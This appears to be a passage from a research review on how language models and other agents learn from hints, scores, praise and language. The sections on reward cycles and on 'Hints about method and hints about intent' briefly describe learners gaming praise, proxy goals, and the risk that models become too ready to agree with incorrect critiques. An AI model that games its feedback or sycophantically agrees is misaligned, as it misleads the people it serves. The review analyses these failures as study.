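Both methods start from problems that a program can mark, such as maths questions with a known answer or coding tasks with tests. One model plays the student and another plays the teacher. The teacher can be an exact copy of the student, because its only advantage is that it sees the reference answer or the test results. Each training episode is a conversation:

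1. The student reads the problem and answers it.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the conversation ends and earns a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher writes a hint, under instructions not to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in view. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
5. Reinforcement learning changes the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

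In meta-learning terms, the conversation is the inner loop and the weight update is the outer loop. The reward covers the whole conversation, so a wrong first answer isn't penalized if the student recovers, except that Cook's team multiplies the reward by 0.7 for each extra turn to favor quick solutions. The student sees a hint only after a wrong answer, so every hint also signals that the answer was wrong. Klissarov and colleagues therefore describe hints as an enriched version of the reward that the network in *RL²* received at each step.

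Unlike Co-Reyes and colleagues' script, a language model can write a different hint in ordinary English for every mistake, and it doesn't need to be an expert. Cook and colleagues found that training with a stronger teacher made little difference to how well the student later used hints. A stronger teacher at test time raised the student's scores because its hints were more informative, so scores in these experiments partly depend on the teacher.

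### What untrained models do with hints

Klissarov and colleagues first gave hints to GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models without any extra training. The tests were university-level applied maths (HardMath2), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), programming contests (Codeforces) and assorted hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds of hints. Larger models generally gained more, and GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, although the two scored about the same before any hints. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

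The teacher could have spoiled the test by giving away answers. The researchers searched every hint for the reference answer and asked a language model to judge whether the hint revealed it. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. That rules out wholesale copying, but a hint can give away most of a solution without containing the answer. In one conversation, according to the student's notes, a hint suggested the form of the solution, two earlier results joined by a particular smooth function, so the student only had to put them together.

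A pair of conversations about a travelling wave shows how an untrained model can fail to use feedback. The student must find how the wave behaves far from its origin. Untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the wave dies away to zero. The teacher replied that the mistake was probably the assumption that the solution becomes small. The model considered this but repeated its answer exactly. After another hint it repeated the answer again, this time without any reasoning. A copy trained with RL²F began with the same answer but dropped it after the first hint, and on its third attempt it correctly answered that the wave settles towards 1.

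The researchers suggest that the untrained model may lack in-context plasticity. Plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information. Researchers usually study it by updating the weights, but here the new information came from the conversation and the weights stayed fixed.

The two conversations are not a clean comparison because the teacher gave different hints. It told the trained model that solutions can approach values other than zero. The teacher's second hint to the untrained model was to add a small correction to the model's existing answer, which could not have led to an answer near 1. Ignoring that hint did no harm, although the untrained model had also ignored the earlier hint, which was right. Across a whole test set, Cook and colleagues calculated how much probability models gave to the correct answer after each hint. This probability rose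 over the conversation in a model trained on successful conversations but showed no clear trend in the untrained model.

### How far the training transfers

Both teams trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, on competition maths and compared it with the same model trained to answer in one turn. The two did about equally well on the first answer, but the model trained on conversations pulled further ahead with each hint. Cook and colleagues trained it on conversations of at most four turns and found that it kept improving for up to ten. The single-turn model fell behind as conversations grew longer, even when they gave it four times as many attempts per problem to match the extra computation. Imitating a collection of successful conversations helped less than reinforcement learning did.

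The gains carried over from maths to code, and in Cook's experiments from code to maths. Klissarov and colleagues went further with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training only on maths conversations, it nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. They then tested it with a teacher in three other subjects:

| Test with a teacher | Untrained | Single-turn training | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
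| ARC-AGI | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

Single-turn training on maths produced no gains on these tests, which is good evidence that the models learned something more general than maths from the conversations. But two-thirds of the total gain came from the 14-point improvement on Linguini, and scores on the other two tests rose by three to four points each.

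The team also ran ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher. In each, the model sends a move, a question or an edit, and the environment responds.

| Task without a teacher | Untrained | Single-turn training | RL²F | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall (grouping clues) | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 | +19.00 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 | +12.50 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 | +8.50 |
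| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 | +3.75 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 | +3.18 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 | +2.31 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 | +1.89 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 | +0.27 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 | −1.00 |
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 | −2.66 |

RL²F beat both alternatives on seven of the ten tasks. It lost to the untrained model on code editing and word chaining, and to single-turn training on circuit decoding. Its average gain over the untrained model was nearly five points, but three tasks accounted for about 84% of it. (Klissarov and colleagues report averages of 51.65 for RL²F and 46.92 for the untrained model, slightly lower than the averages of these columns, 53.5 and 48.8, but the gap is almost the same.) The loss on code editing is surprising given the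 gain on Codeforces, where a teacher was present to interpret the test results.

### Problems revealed a piece at a time

People often spread a request over several messages. The Lost in Conversation benchmark simulates this by splitting a fully specified problem into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one per turn. Models do much worse this way than when they see everything at once. Cook and colleagues tested their trained models on this benchmark, although in training the student had always seen the complete problem at the start.

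The untrained Gemma model solved 92.0% of the maths problems when it saw each one whole and 62.7% when they came in pieces. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised the piecemeal score only to 63.7%. Training on conversations raised it to 69.9%, although the model had never practised on problems delivered in pieces. The model trained on conversations solved 94.1% of the same problems when it saw them whole, so most of the gap between the two formats remained.

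A model can lose marks here by answering too early, because its guess about the missing details stays in the conversation and can mislead it later. Asking a question would be better, but the training described so far produced question-asking only slowly. The team therefore added Q-priming, a stage before reinforcement learning that teaches it directly. They generated practice conversations and sometimes replaced the student model's wrong answers with questions. The chance of replacement fell by a quarter with each turn, so most of the questions came early. To make the questions informative, they showed the student the reference answer when prompting it to write them. The student then learned to imitate these conversations.

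On the piecemeal problems, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the untrained one to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts. Q-priming also improved accuracy on ordinary competition maths. It is less clear how much the questions helped on the piecemeal problems, because the simulated user gives the next piece every turn whether or not the model asks for it. Asking "what is the price per ticket?" may help only because the model avoids a bad guess while it waits. A good question would help more with a real person who answers it.

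It is also odd to learn to ask from questions written by somebody who knows the answer. That person can ask directly about the missing step, whereas a lost student first has to find out where it went wrong. Co-Reyes and colleagues' expert was the same kind of teacher, because it never had to search.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) addresses the same weakness differently. It trains the model to respond to problems given in stages, using the model's performance on the complete problem as an anchor. The training data were grade-school maths questions that GPT-4o split into successive instructions, and the paper reports that the benefits extended to code and summarisation.

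### Hints about method and hints about intent

In all of this training, the student knows from the start that the teacher wants the right answer to the problem. The hints concern how to reach it. They are like "that sum is wrong" in the kitchen errand, and none of them corrects the student's understanding of the goal, as "I wanted the other mug" would.

One could object that the difference is only one of labels. The teacher has private knowledge, the student must act on signals that depend on it, and Cook and colleagues formalise this with the same kind of mathematics as an assistance game. They add that the private knowledge could also be a full specification of an ambiguous problem, or whatever a human user knows. On this view, the correct answer corresponds to the hidden goal, and training on maths is practice for finding out what people want.

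The most important difference is whether the student could have worked out the private knowledge alone. A maths problem determines its own answer, so a student can test a hint against the mathematics. One trained model did this when the teacher told it to drop a term from an equation. It first thought its equation was correct, then tried a different scaling and concluded that the teacher was right. A robot cannot find out from the contents of a cupboard whether its principal prefers the green mug. To learn that, it needs some idea of how a person who wants the green mug would talk, compared with a person who wants the white one. Maths hints give no practice at that comparison because every teacher wants the same thing.

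In the RL²F paper's self-correction experiment, Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the reference answer, then had it act as both student and teacher. It did better this way than with a teacher who knew the solution. That is plausible for maths, where a more careful reading can expose a mistake, but self-criticism could not have told the robot which mug to bring.

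Two of the ten tasks without a teacher come closest to inferring intent. RL²F raised the score on eliciting user preferences by 3.18 points, to 32.50, and the score on movie recommendations by 0.27 points, to 69.61. Single-turn training, which should have no bearing on either task, lowered the same scores by 1.92 and 1.12 points. The paper gives no margins of error, so the movie result is indistinguishable from no effect and the preference result is weak evidence of improvement at best.

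Yet the example that opens the RL²F paper is about intent. After a long explanation, a user writes "be concise". One commercial model replies that it will be concise from now on but leaves the explanation unchanged, while another shortens the explanation. Klissarov's team regards the shortened explanation as what the user obviously meant. The words fit either reading, so choosing between them requires guessing what the user meant. The team's training may well make a model more willing to revise its last answer, which would help in this case, but it doesn't teach the model to weigh the two readings.

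Training with a teacher that is almost always right could also make a model too ready to agree. Klissarov and colleagues raise this worry themselves, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to respond to critiques may also follow incorrect ones. Cook and colleagues assume in their experiments that the task goal stays the same throughout the conversation, and they leave cases where the user's intent changes to future work.

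### Learning a traveller's preferences from her choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveller then says whether the recommendation was right and which flight she chose. Her preferences define the model's goal, but she never describes them, so the model can infer them only from her choices.

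The simulated traveller's hidden goal is a set of four weights, one for each feature. Each weight takes one of five values, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones, with indifference in the middle. That makes 625 combinations. Leaving out the traveller who is indifferent to all four features gives 624, the number of simulated users in the study. Identifying one of them takes about 9.3 bits of information. A choice among three flights provides at most 1.6 bits, so five rounds provide at most 7.9. Even a perfect reasoner therefore can't always identify the traveller, though it can often predict her choices without knowing her exact weights.

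The researchers built a perfect reasoner called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and uses them to recommend the flight with the highest expected value. After each round, the researchers measured how often an assistant could predict the traveller's choice in 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant scored 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

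Ordinary language models improved little between the first round and the fifth. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the best of the eight models tested, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant's part improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that without special training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

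### Guesses as better lessons than answers

To train the models, Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each traveller, 6,240 in all, and fine-tuned three smaller models to imitate the assistant in them. In one version, the assistant was an oracle that always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. In the other it was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guesses wrongly in the early rounds. The models learned more from the guesses. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B after the last round:

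| Task | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The order was the same for the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on all three tasks, although the advantage of the guesses shrank to three points for Qwen on the shopping task. Training covered only flights. The hotel task has the same structure with different features, while the shopping task uses real products with written descriptions and replaces a traveller's four weights with a list of wishes such as "machine washable" or "size XL". The transfer to shopping matters because a Bayesian Assistant would be hard to write for that task. Models fine-tuned directly on shopping still did better.

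In Qiu's comparison, models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from an oracle's right answers. Before the traveller has chosen anything, the oracle's recommendation depends on facts that aren't in the conversation, so a model that imitates it must try to predict something it has no access to. The Bayesian Assistant's guess follows from the evidence so far, so the model can learn the rule that produces it. In principle the right answers should eventually teach the same rule, because over many travellers the model would see how often each kind of flight is the right answer given the same evidence. Lee and colleagues' network learned from labels of this kind. Qiu's comparison may therefore show only that models learn the skill faster from good guesses.

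The simulated traveller asked the trained models to rate her preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated recommendations from these ratings, and they were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations. So the models could describe what they had learned about her better than they could act on it, a comparison that was not possible in *RL²* because its agents could not be asked what they had learned.

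Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal representations of the same models. On held-out flights, the model trained on guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the model trained on right answers. Simple readouts of the middle layers recovered an approximate belief about the traveller from both models, more accurately from the one trained on guesses. The model trained on right answers had learned more about the traveller than it used in its recommendations. Changing these internal beliefs directly partly changed the recommendations. Transplanting beliefs from the model trained on guesses into the other raised its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant but did not close the gap.

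This is some of the best evidence that a trained agent can hold something like an explicit belief about a hidden goal, rather than a habit that happens to produce good recommendations. The evidence is partial, because how accurately the researchers could read a belief out of the network did not predict how closely its choices matched the ideal ones.

### Real travellers

The simulated travellers always chose according to their weights, and every set of weights was equally common. To test the models with real people, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets of three. The models trained on guesses improved from round to round and consistently beat those trained on right answers. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that every choice reflects a person's preferences and so does worse when people contradict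 themselves.

All the assistants did much worse with people than with simulations, because participants often chose flights that didn't fit the preferences they had just stated. For participants whose choices were perfectly consistent, the trained model did much better than the untrained one. Across all 500 participants, its advantage held only for some model families.

The untrained models did well with people without learning anything about the individual, because most people like cheap flights. This is the same kind of proxy goal that an agent learns when there is a coin at the end of every level. An assistant that always recommends the cheapest flight will score well on average, but it will keep failing the minority who would pay more to leave after lunch, however many times they choose the later flight. An evaluation of such assistants needs to report results separately for people with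 unusual tastes.

In the flight task, the assistant can't choose what it learns, because the three flights arrive at random. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that picks its own questions. For movie recommendations, the agent keeps a belief about eight weights that describe the user's taste. At each turn it asks the user to compare the pair of films it expects to learn most from, and it interprets the answer with the Bradley–Terry formula. It finally recommends the unseen film that ranks highest under its belief. The language models learn to copy both its questions and its beliefs from invented episodes that don't overlap with the benchmark. These questions are about what somebody wants, unlike maths hints, and RL²F gained almost nothing on tasks like movie recommendation.

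### Training with nothing but "try again"

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models with minimal feedback. After each wrong answer, the model sees only a phrase such as "try again", which is much less informative than a hint from a teacher that has seen the solution. A right answer ends the conversation. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already used a similar method with a small model, which also improved slightly on problems where it had only one attempt.

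Liu's team first measured the kind of repetition seen in the DeepMind transcripts. They trained a model to answer maths problems in one turn, then let it try each problem up to five times. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Other groups' models showed the same tendency. One 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a new answer 38.0% of the time before single-turn reinforcement learning and 15.4% afterwards.

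If a model ignores the conversation and draws each answer independently from the same distribution $q(y)$, two answers coincide with probability $\sum_y q(y)^2$. This probability is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out the answers are. For example, if the model splits its probability evenly between two answers, two attempts match half the time. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earned reward, so entropy falls and repetition rises. The model can avoid this only by taking its earlier failures into account.

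The training reward pushes in that direction. If the model first succeeds on turn $n$ of a conversation lasting $T$ turns, and $E$ of its answers were distinct, it earns

$$R = \gamma^{n} - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first part pays for early success and the second charges for repetition. With $\gamma = 0.5$, models needed about 10% fewer attempts than with a flat reward and solved about as many problems.

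A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52.3% of maths problems within five attempts before training, 79.7% after single-turn training and 88.5% after training with "try again". Single-turn maths training lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.2% to 66.8%, while training with "try again" raised it to 85.2%. However, when the team trained the same model on trivia questions instead, "try again" slightly reduced its scores on two of the other maths tests.

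Very little of this improvement can come from information in the feedback, because a maths problem may have any number as its answer and ruling out one barely narrows the options. "Try again" prompts the model to recompute, which helps with problems it could have solved by itself. The exact wording did not affect the results, but removing the words lowered the peak success rate.

A verdict of right or wrong is much more informative when a question has few possible answers, but the trained model still doesn't use all of that information. MMLU questions have four options. If the model saw those options, it could find the right one within four attempts by never repeating an answer, yet it failed on nearly 15% of questions after five. The agent told "you are in the wrong room" had the same problem, but worse. A robot looking for the right mug among eight would have to rely entirely on elimination,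 and training a model to reconsider its reasoning is different from teaching it to keep track of what it has ruled out.

### Scores placed in the prompt

Some researchers hope that models can use feedback without extra training. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), the model attempts a task, a program or the model itself gives the attempt a numerical score, and the next prompt contains all earlier attempts with their scores, each labelled as a reward. The instructions alternate between trying something different and building on the best attempt so far. On arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and olympiad maths, the answers improved as attempts accumulated, and the method beat two established techniques in which the model criticises itself in words.

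Song's team concludes that language models do reinforcement learning as they read, while their weights stay frozen. Their evidence is a list of signs one would expect from such learning, including a drop in performance when the team cut the record short or removed the rewards.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They kept the attempts in the prompt but flipped the scores so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst, replaced them with random values, or deleted them. On two coding benchmarks and the simulated science tasks, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved in every case, by nearly as much as with true scores. Flipping the scores slightly reduced performance on the coding tasks, so the model did use the scores, but very little.

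In a second experiment, Kwon's team held the earlier attempts fixed and compared true, random and flipped scores across six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of 360 combinations of model and task, 213 showed no improvement over answering from scratch. Another 133 improved, but did as well or better with random or flipped scores. True scores beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 combinations, and some of those wins were probably luck.

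Showing a model earlier attempts makes it more likely to copy them. When the Qwen model saw ten earlier programs, the share of its outputs that reproduced one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. The worst program gained more than the best. The model wrote the worst one 0.7% of the time without seeing any programs and 3.1% of the time after seeing it. Adding true scores helped, reducing this to 2.5% and raising the figure for the best program from 1.8% to 3.0%. But Kwon and colleagues estimate that a score has only about 14% as much influence on the model as the presence of the attempt. An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), found that models learned well from right-or-wrong rewards only when the researchers removed the failures from the record, as one would expect if models treat past attempts as demonstrations. Showing such a model failed attempts with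 low marks, in the hope that it will avoid them, may therefore make it more likely to repeat them.

The disagreement between Kwon's team and Song's team isn't settled. Missing instructions don't explain it, because Kwon's team found the same result when prompts told the model to explore or to reason about rewards. The teams may disagree because Kwon's team used mostly small models, while Song's team used GPT-4.1 for the arithmetic puzzles.

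Kwon's tasks also make scores easy to ignore. A coding problem states what the program should do, so a competent model can often judge for itself which of its attempts came closest, and a score of 0.3 adds little. But if the robot's principal gives the white mug three out of ten, her score may be the only evidence of what she wants. Flipping the scores in a task with a hidden goal, like the booking assistant's, would show whether a model can learn from scores what somebody wants.

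## Experiments on how people teach

An agent can learn a person's goal from her scores only if it interprets them as she intends. Scripted teachers in simulated experiments usually score every attempt against the same fixed standard, but people often don't.

### Scores that depend on the learner's past

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer gave feedback with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) through "do nothing" (0) to praise and treats (50).

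The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. On its third and last attempt, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Only the dog's history differed. Some trainers had a "bad" dog that had walked straight through the green squares twice. Others had an "alright" dog that had already taken the third route twice, or a "good" dog that had taken the shortest route twice. These are the scores for the first step of the last attempt, which was the same for all of them:

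| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most trainers praised the step if the dog had done worse before, and most punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people score an action against what the learner currently does. They model this with the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

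where $V^{\pi}$ is the total reward the learner can expect from state $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q^{\pi}$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual. Dong and colleagues' judge also used an advantage, but measured it against perfect behaviour, so it was never positive. When the standard is the learner's own behaviour, the sign can change. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 0, 5 and 10. A learner that always takes the worst action gets +5 for trying the middle one. Once it has learned to take the best, the middle one gets −5.

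The dog experiment only partly fits this model. A dog that repeats its usual route is neither improving nor getting worse, so the formula predicts a score of zero, yet the "alright" dogs got the lowest average. The difference between them and the "good" dogs wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps trainers also held the dog to a fixed standard, the shortest route, which it still hadn't found. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points, so any single formula would mispredict some trainers' scores.

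MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that treats each score as an estimate of the advantage, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so the robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a score arrived. COACH therefore credits each score to slightly earlier decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft. COACH learns by changing the agent's weights, but an agent that adapts in context with frozen weights would have to allow for the same delay.

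### Reading improvement as quality

Suppose a principal is guiding a robot towards a spot on the floor, and its four attempts end 6, 4, 3 and 3 steps away. She scores each attempt by how much closer it came than the one before:

| Attempt | Steps from the target | Her score | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that treats her scores as measures of quality will pick the second attempt as the best, although the third and fourth ended closer. If it repeats the second attempt, it ends up 4 steps away again, and she gives it −1 instead of the earlier +2. An agent that treats the scores as measures of improvement can add them up, and the totals rank the attempts correctly.

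Adding up the scores isn't a safe default either. If she had scored quality, as minus the distance, her scores would have been −6, −4, −3 and −3. An agent that took these for improvements would conclude that every attempt was worse than the last, when none of them was. The agent can get evidence about whether a person is scoring quality or improvement by doing the same thing twice. Someone scoring quality should give the same score again, while someone scoring improvement should give zero the second time. In the table, the third and fourth attempts ended equally close but got different scores, which suggests she is scoring improvement, unless she noticed some other difference between them.

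This mistake could affect the language models that Song and colleagues prompted with earlier attempts and their scores. Some of their prompts tell the model to build on its best attempt so far. That makes sense when a program scores quality, but if a person scored improvement instead, the prompt would send the model back to its second attempt.

### Praise as a message

A different problem arises if the agent tries to maximize its total score. Suppose the principal gives +1 for each step towards the target and −1 for each step away. Walking back and forth then earns nothing. But if she is gentler about mistakes and gives only −0.5 for a step away, the agent earns 0.5 each time it steps back and then forward.

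If the target is four steps away and each attempt ends on arrival or after ten steps, going straight there earns 4 points. An agent that takes three steps forward, goes back and forth three times and arrives on its tenth step earns 5.5. With no step limit, it could earn more by never arriving. A loop that earns points on each pass is called a positive reward cycle, and it exists only if the steps back lose fewer points than the steps forward earn.

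Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these cycles to find out what people mean by praise. A teacher who gives rewards as incentives should avoid creating cycles, or remove them when the learner starts to exploit them. A teacher who uses rewards to say "that was the right step" has no reason to do either, because a learner who understands the message doesn't need it repeated.

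The task was to guide a dog through a yard of nine tiles, along a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, without it stepping on the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 dogs, each of which took a single step, together covering every possible move. The teachers also said whether a dog would like certain mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that would let a dog collect total positive feedback by walking in a loop. On one six-step loop that left the path, crossed the garden and returned to the start, the average feedback added up to +1.20, on a scale where a few treats are worth 1.

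Most of the teachers used one of two styles. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded nearly any step that landed on the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second style. They suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest.

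The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people to test whether people treat praise as a message and biscuits as payment. Half could give only physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and half could give only words. Cycles appeared about equally often in both groups, in the feedback of 36 out of 40 people in one and 35 out of 40 in the other.

Teachers might also create cycles early on and remove them later. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop and received an average total of +0.67 from 37 teachers. In a longer version with 41 teachers and seven perfect days, the total was +0.19, not distinguishable from zero. People had gradually reduced their praise, although they still rewarded each correct step. This is the weakest evidence for the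 claim that people use praise only as a message, since fading praise also removes incentives, though slowly. Ho and colleagues note that they tested only one loop and that others may still have had a positive total.

The final three experiments used learners that actually responded to feedback. In each, 180 people trained one of six kinds of learner for ten days. Four kinds tried to maximise their rewards. The other two treated rewards as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. People taught all six kinds to stay on the path, but only the two that treated rewards as evidence reliably learned to go into the house. The other four kept collecting praise on the path.

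People didn't adapt when this happened. They reduced their praise no more for the learners that exploited it than for the others, and in one experiment they gave slightly more praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were among the best at exploiting it. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. The reward-maximising learners could still be trained. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival, and punished steps into the garden or backwards, eventually taught every kind.

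The learners were imaginary, though, and had no motives beyond their teacher's feedback. A real dog may be tired or want to do something else, and Ho and colleagues leave such motives to future work. Other research also suggests that people think of discipline as communication. According to *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expect a punishment that only sends a message to work as well as one that imposes a loss on the offender.

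A meta-trained agent could be either kind of learner, depending on how it was trained. In *RL²*, the network receives as input at each step the reward it was trained to maximise. If a person's scores replaced that input after training, the network might pursue praise for its own sake. If training instead rewards the agent for achieving the hidden goal and provides the teacher's scores only as an input, praise brings no reward and the scores are useful only as evidence about the goal. The agent still has to learn how to interpret that evidence. People praise progress and lose interest once the learner succeeds, and the agent won't learn this from a scripted teacher that scores every attempt by a fixed standard.

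### What people say when they can say anything

Co-Reyes and colleagues used a script that named the next step after every failed attempt. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined what people say when they can choose the form of their feedback. The 208 participants worked in pairs. In each of ten levels, one partner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the other partner, the teacher, could see the values, which depended on colour and shape. For example, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. After each level, the teacher could send any messages they liked.

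The messages took three forms. Some judged the attempt ("Keep it up excellent"), some described what was valuable ("The light-blue squares are high valued"), and some named a better action ("Top left would have been better"). Judgements appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and better actions in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to judgements as the learner's score improved. This trend reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level.

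The form of feedback most like the script's was the rarest. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the task, since it is harder to spell out the best set of objects to collect than to say which kinds are good. In a building with coloured doors, people might more often give instructions like "Enter the blue room", which are easy to say. But the change in feedback over time probably matters for other tasks too. A teacher who starts with explanations and ends with "good job" gives most of the information early, so an agent that attends mainly to the latest message would lose it.

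The researchers then built artificial learners to interpret messages like these. They assumed that the sentiment ζ of a message, meaning how positive or negative its wording is, reflects the value of whatever the message is about:

$$\zeta = \mathbf{f}^{\top} w + \text{noise}.$$

Here $w$ lists the hidden values of the kinds of object, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists the kinds that the message refers to. For "good job", $\mathbf{f}$ covers the objects the learner has just collected. For "top left would have been better", it covers the objects in that corner, and for a sentence about pink squares, it covers only the pink squares. Metz and colleagues made the same assumption about scores, but here it applies to whichever objects the message refers to.

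The "literal" learner uses only this formula. The "pragmatic" learner adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It takes a mention without a judgment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it assumes that anything a message leaves out is probably not worth collecting. The third learner is a small neural network trained on the earlier pairs' conversations to predict the hidden values directly, and tested on teachers and values it had not seen. It is the closest of the three to a meta-trained agent, because it learned in advance to interpret teachers' messages and then did so for new teachers with its weights fixed. The researchers compare this to training a cleaning robot in the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner.

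Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible, averaged over ten levels:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human (from the earlier pairs) | 44.3 |

The two extra rules raised the pragmatic learner's score by about eight points, bringing it close to people's scores, even though people could also see their own scores as they went. In the theory section, a robot could infer from "Do not go into the water" that its principal didn't simply want it to stand still. Something similar seems to happen here, since teachers expect the learner to notice what they mention and what they don't.

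With a single teacher, the neural network did no better than the literal learner. It did better when the researchers gave it messages from many different teachers in turn, and they suggest that it was vulnerable to individual teachers' habits of speech. It also misread descriptions of what to avoid, which were rare in its 388 training episodes. More data might well fix that. Some teachers sent irrelevant messages or didn't understand the task, and the researchers kept those conversations in the data, reasoning that real feedback contains them.

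### Showing against telling

In the 4×4 room, "the red one, wherever it is" gave the robot more information than a demonstration did. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language and demonstrations directly, with people as both teachers and learners. In the first experiment, 208 pairs played a similar collecting game, in which each object was worth +1 or −1 according to a rule about its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. After each of the ten levels, some teachers wrote messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. At the end, the learners had to give the values of all eight kinds of object.

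Watching and reading both worked for the simplest rules, which depended on one feature. Learners in both groups made more mistakes on more complicated rules, but accuracy dropped more among those who had watched demonstrations. These learners also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For instance, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that all triangles are good and everything else is bad. Neither method conveyed the hardest rules well.

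Language has an advantage over demonstration here because a teacher can state the rule itself. One message referred to "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", which covers every later level. A learner watching a demonstration has to infer the rule from a few examples.

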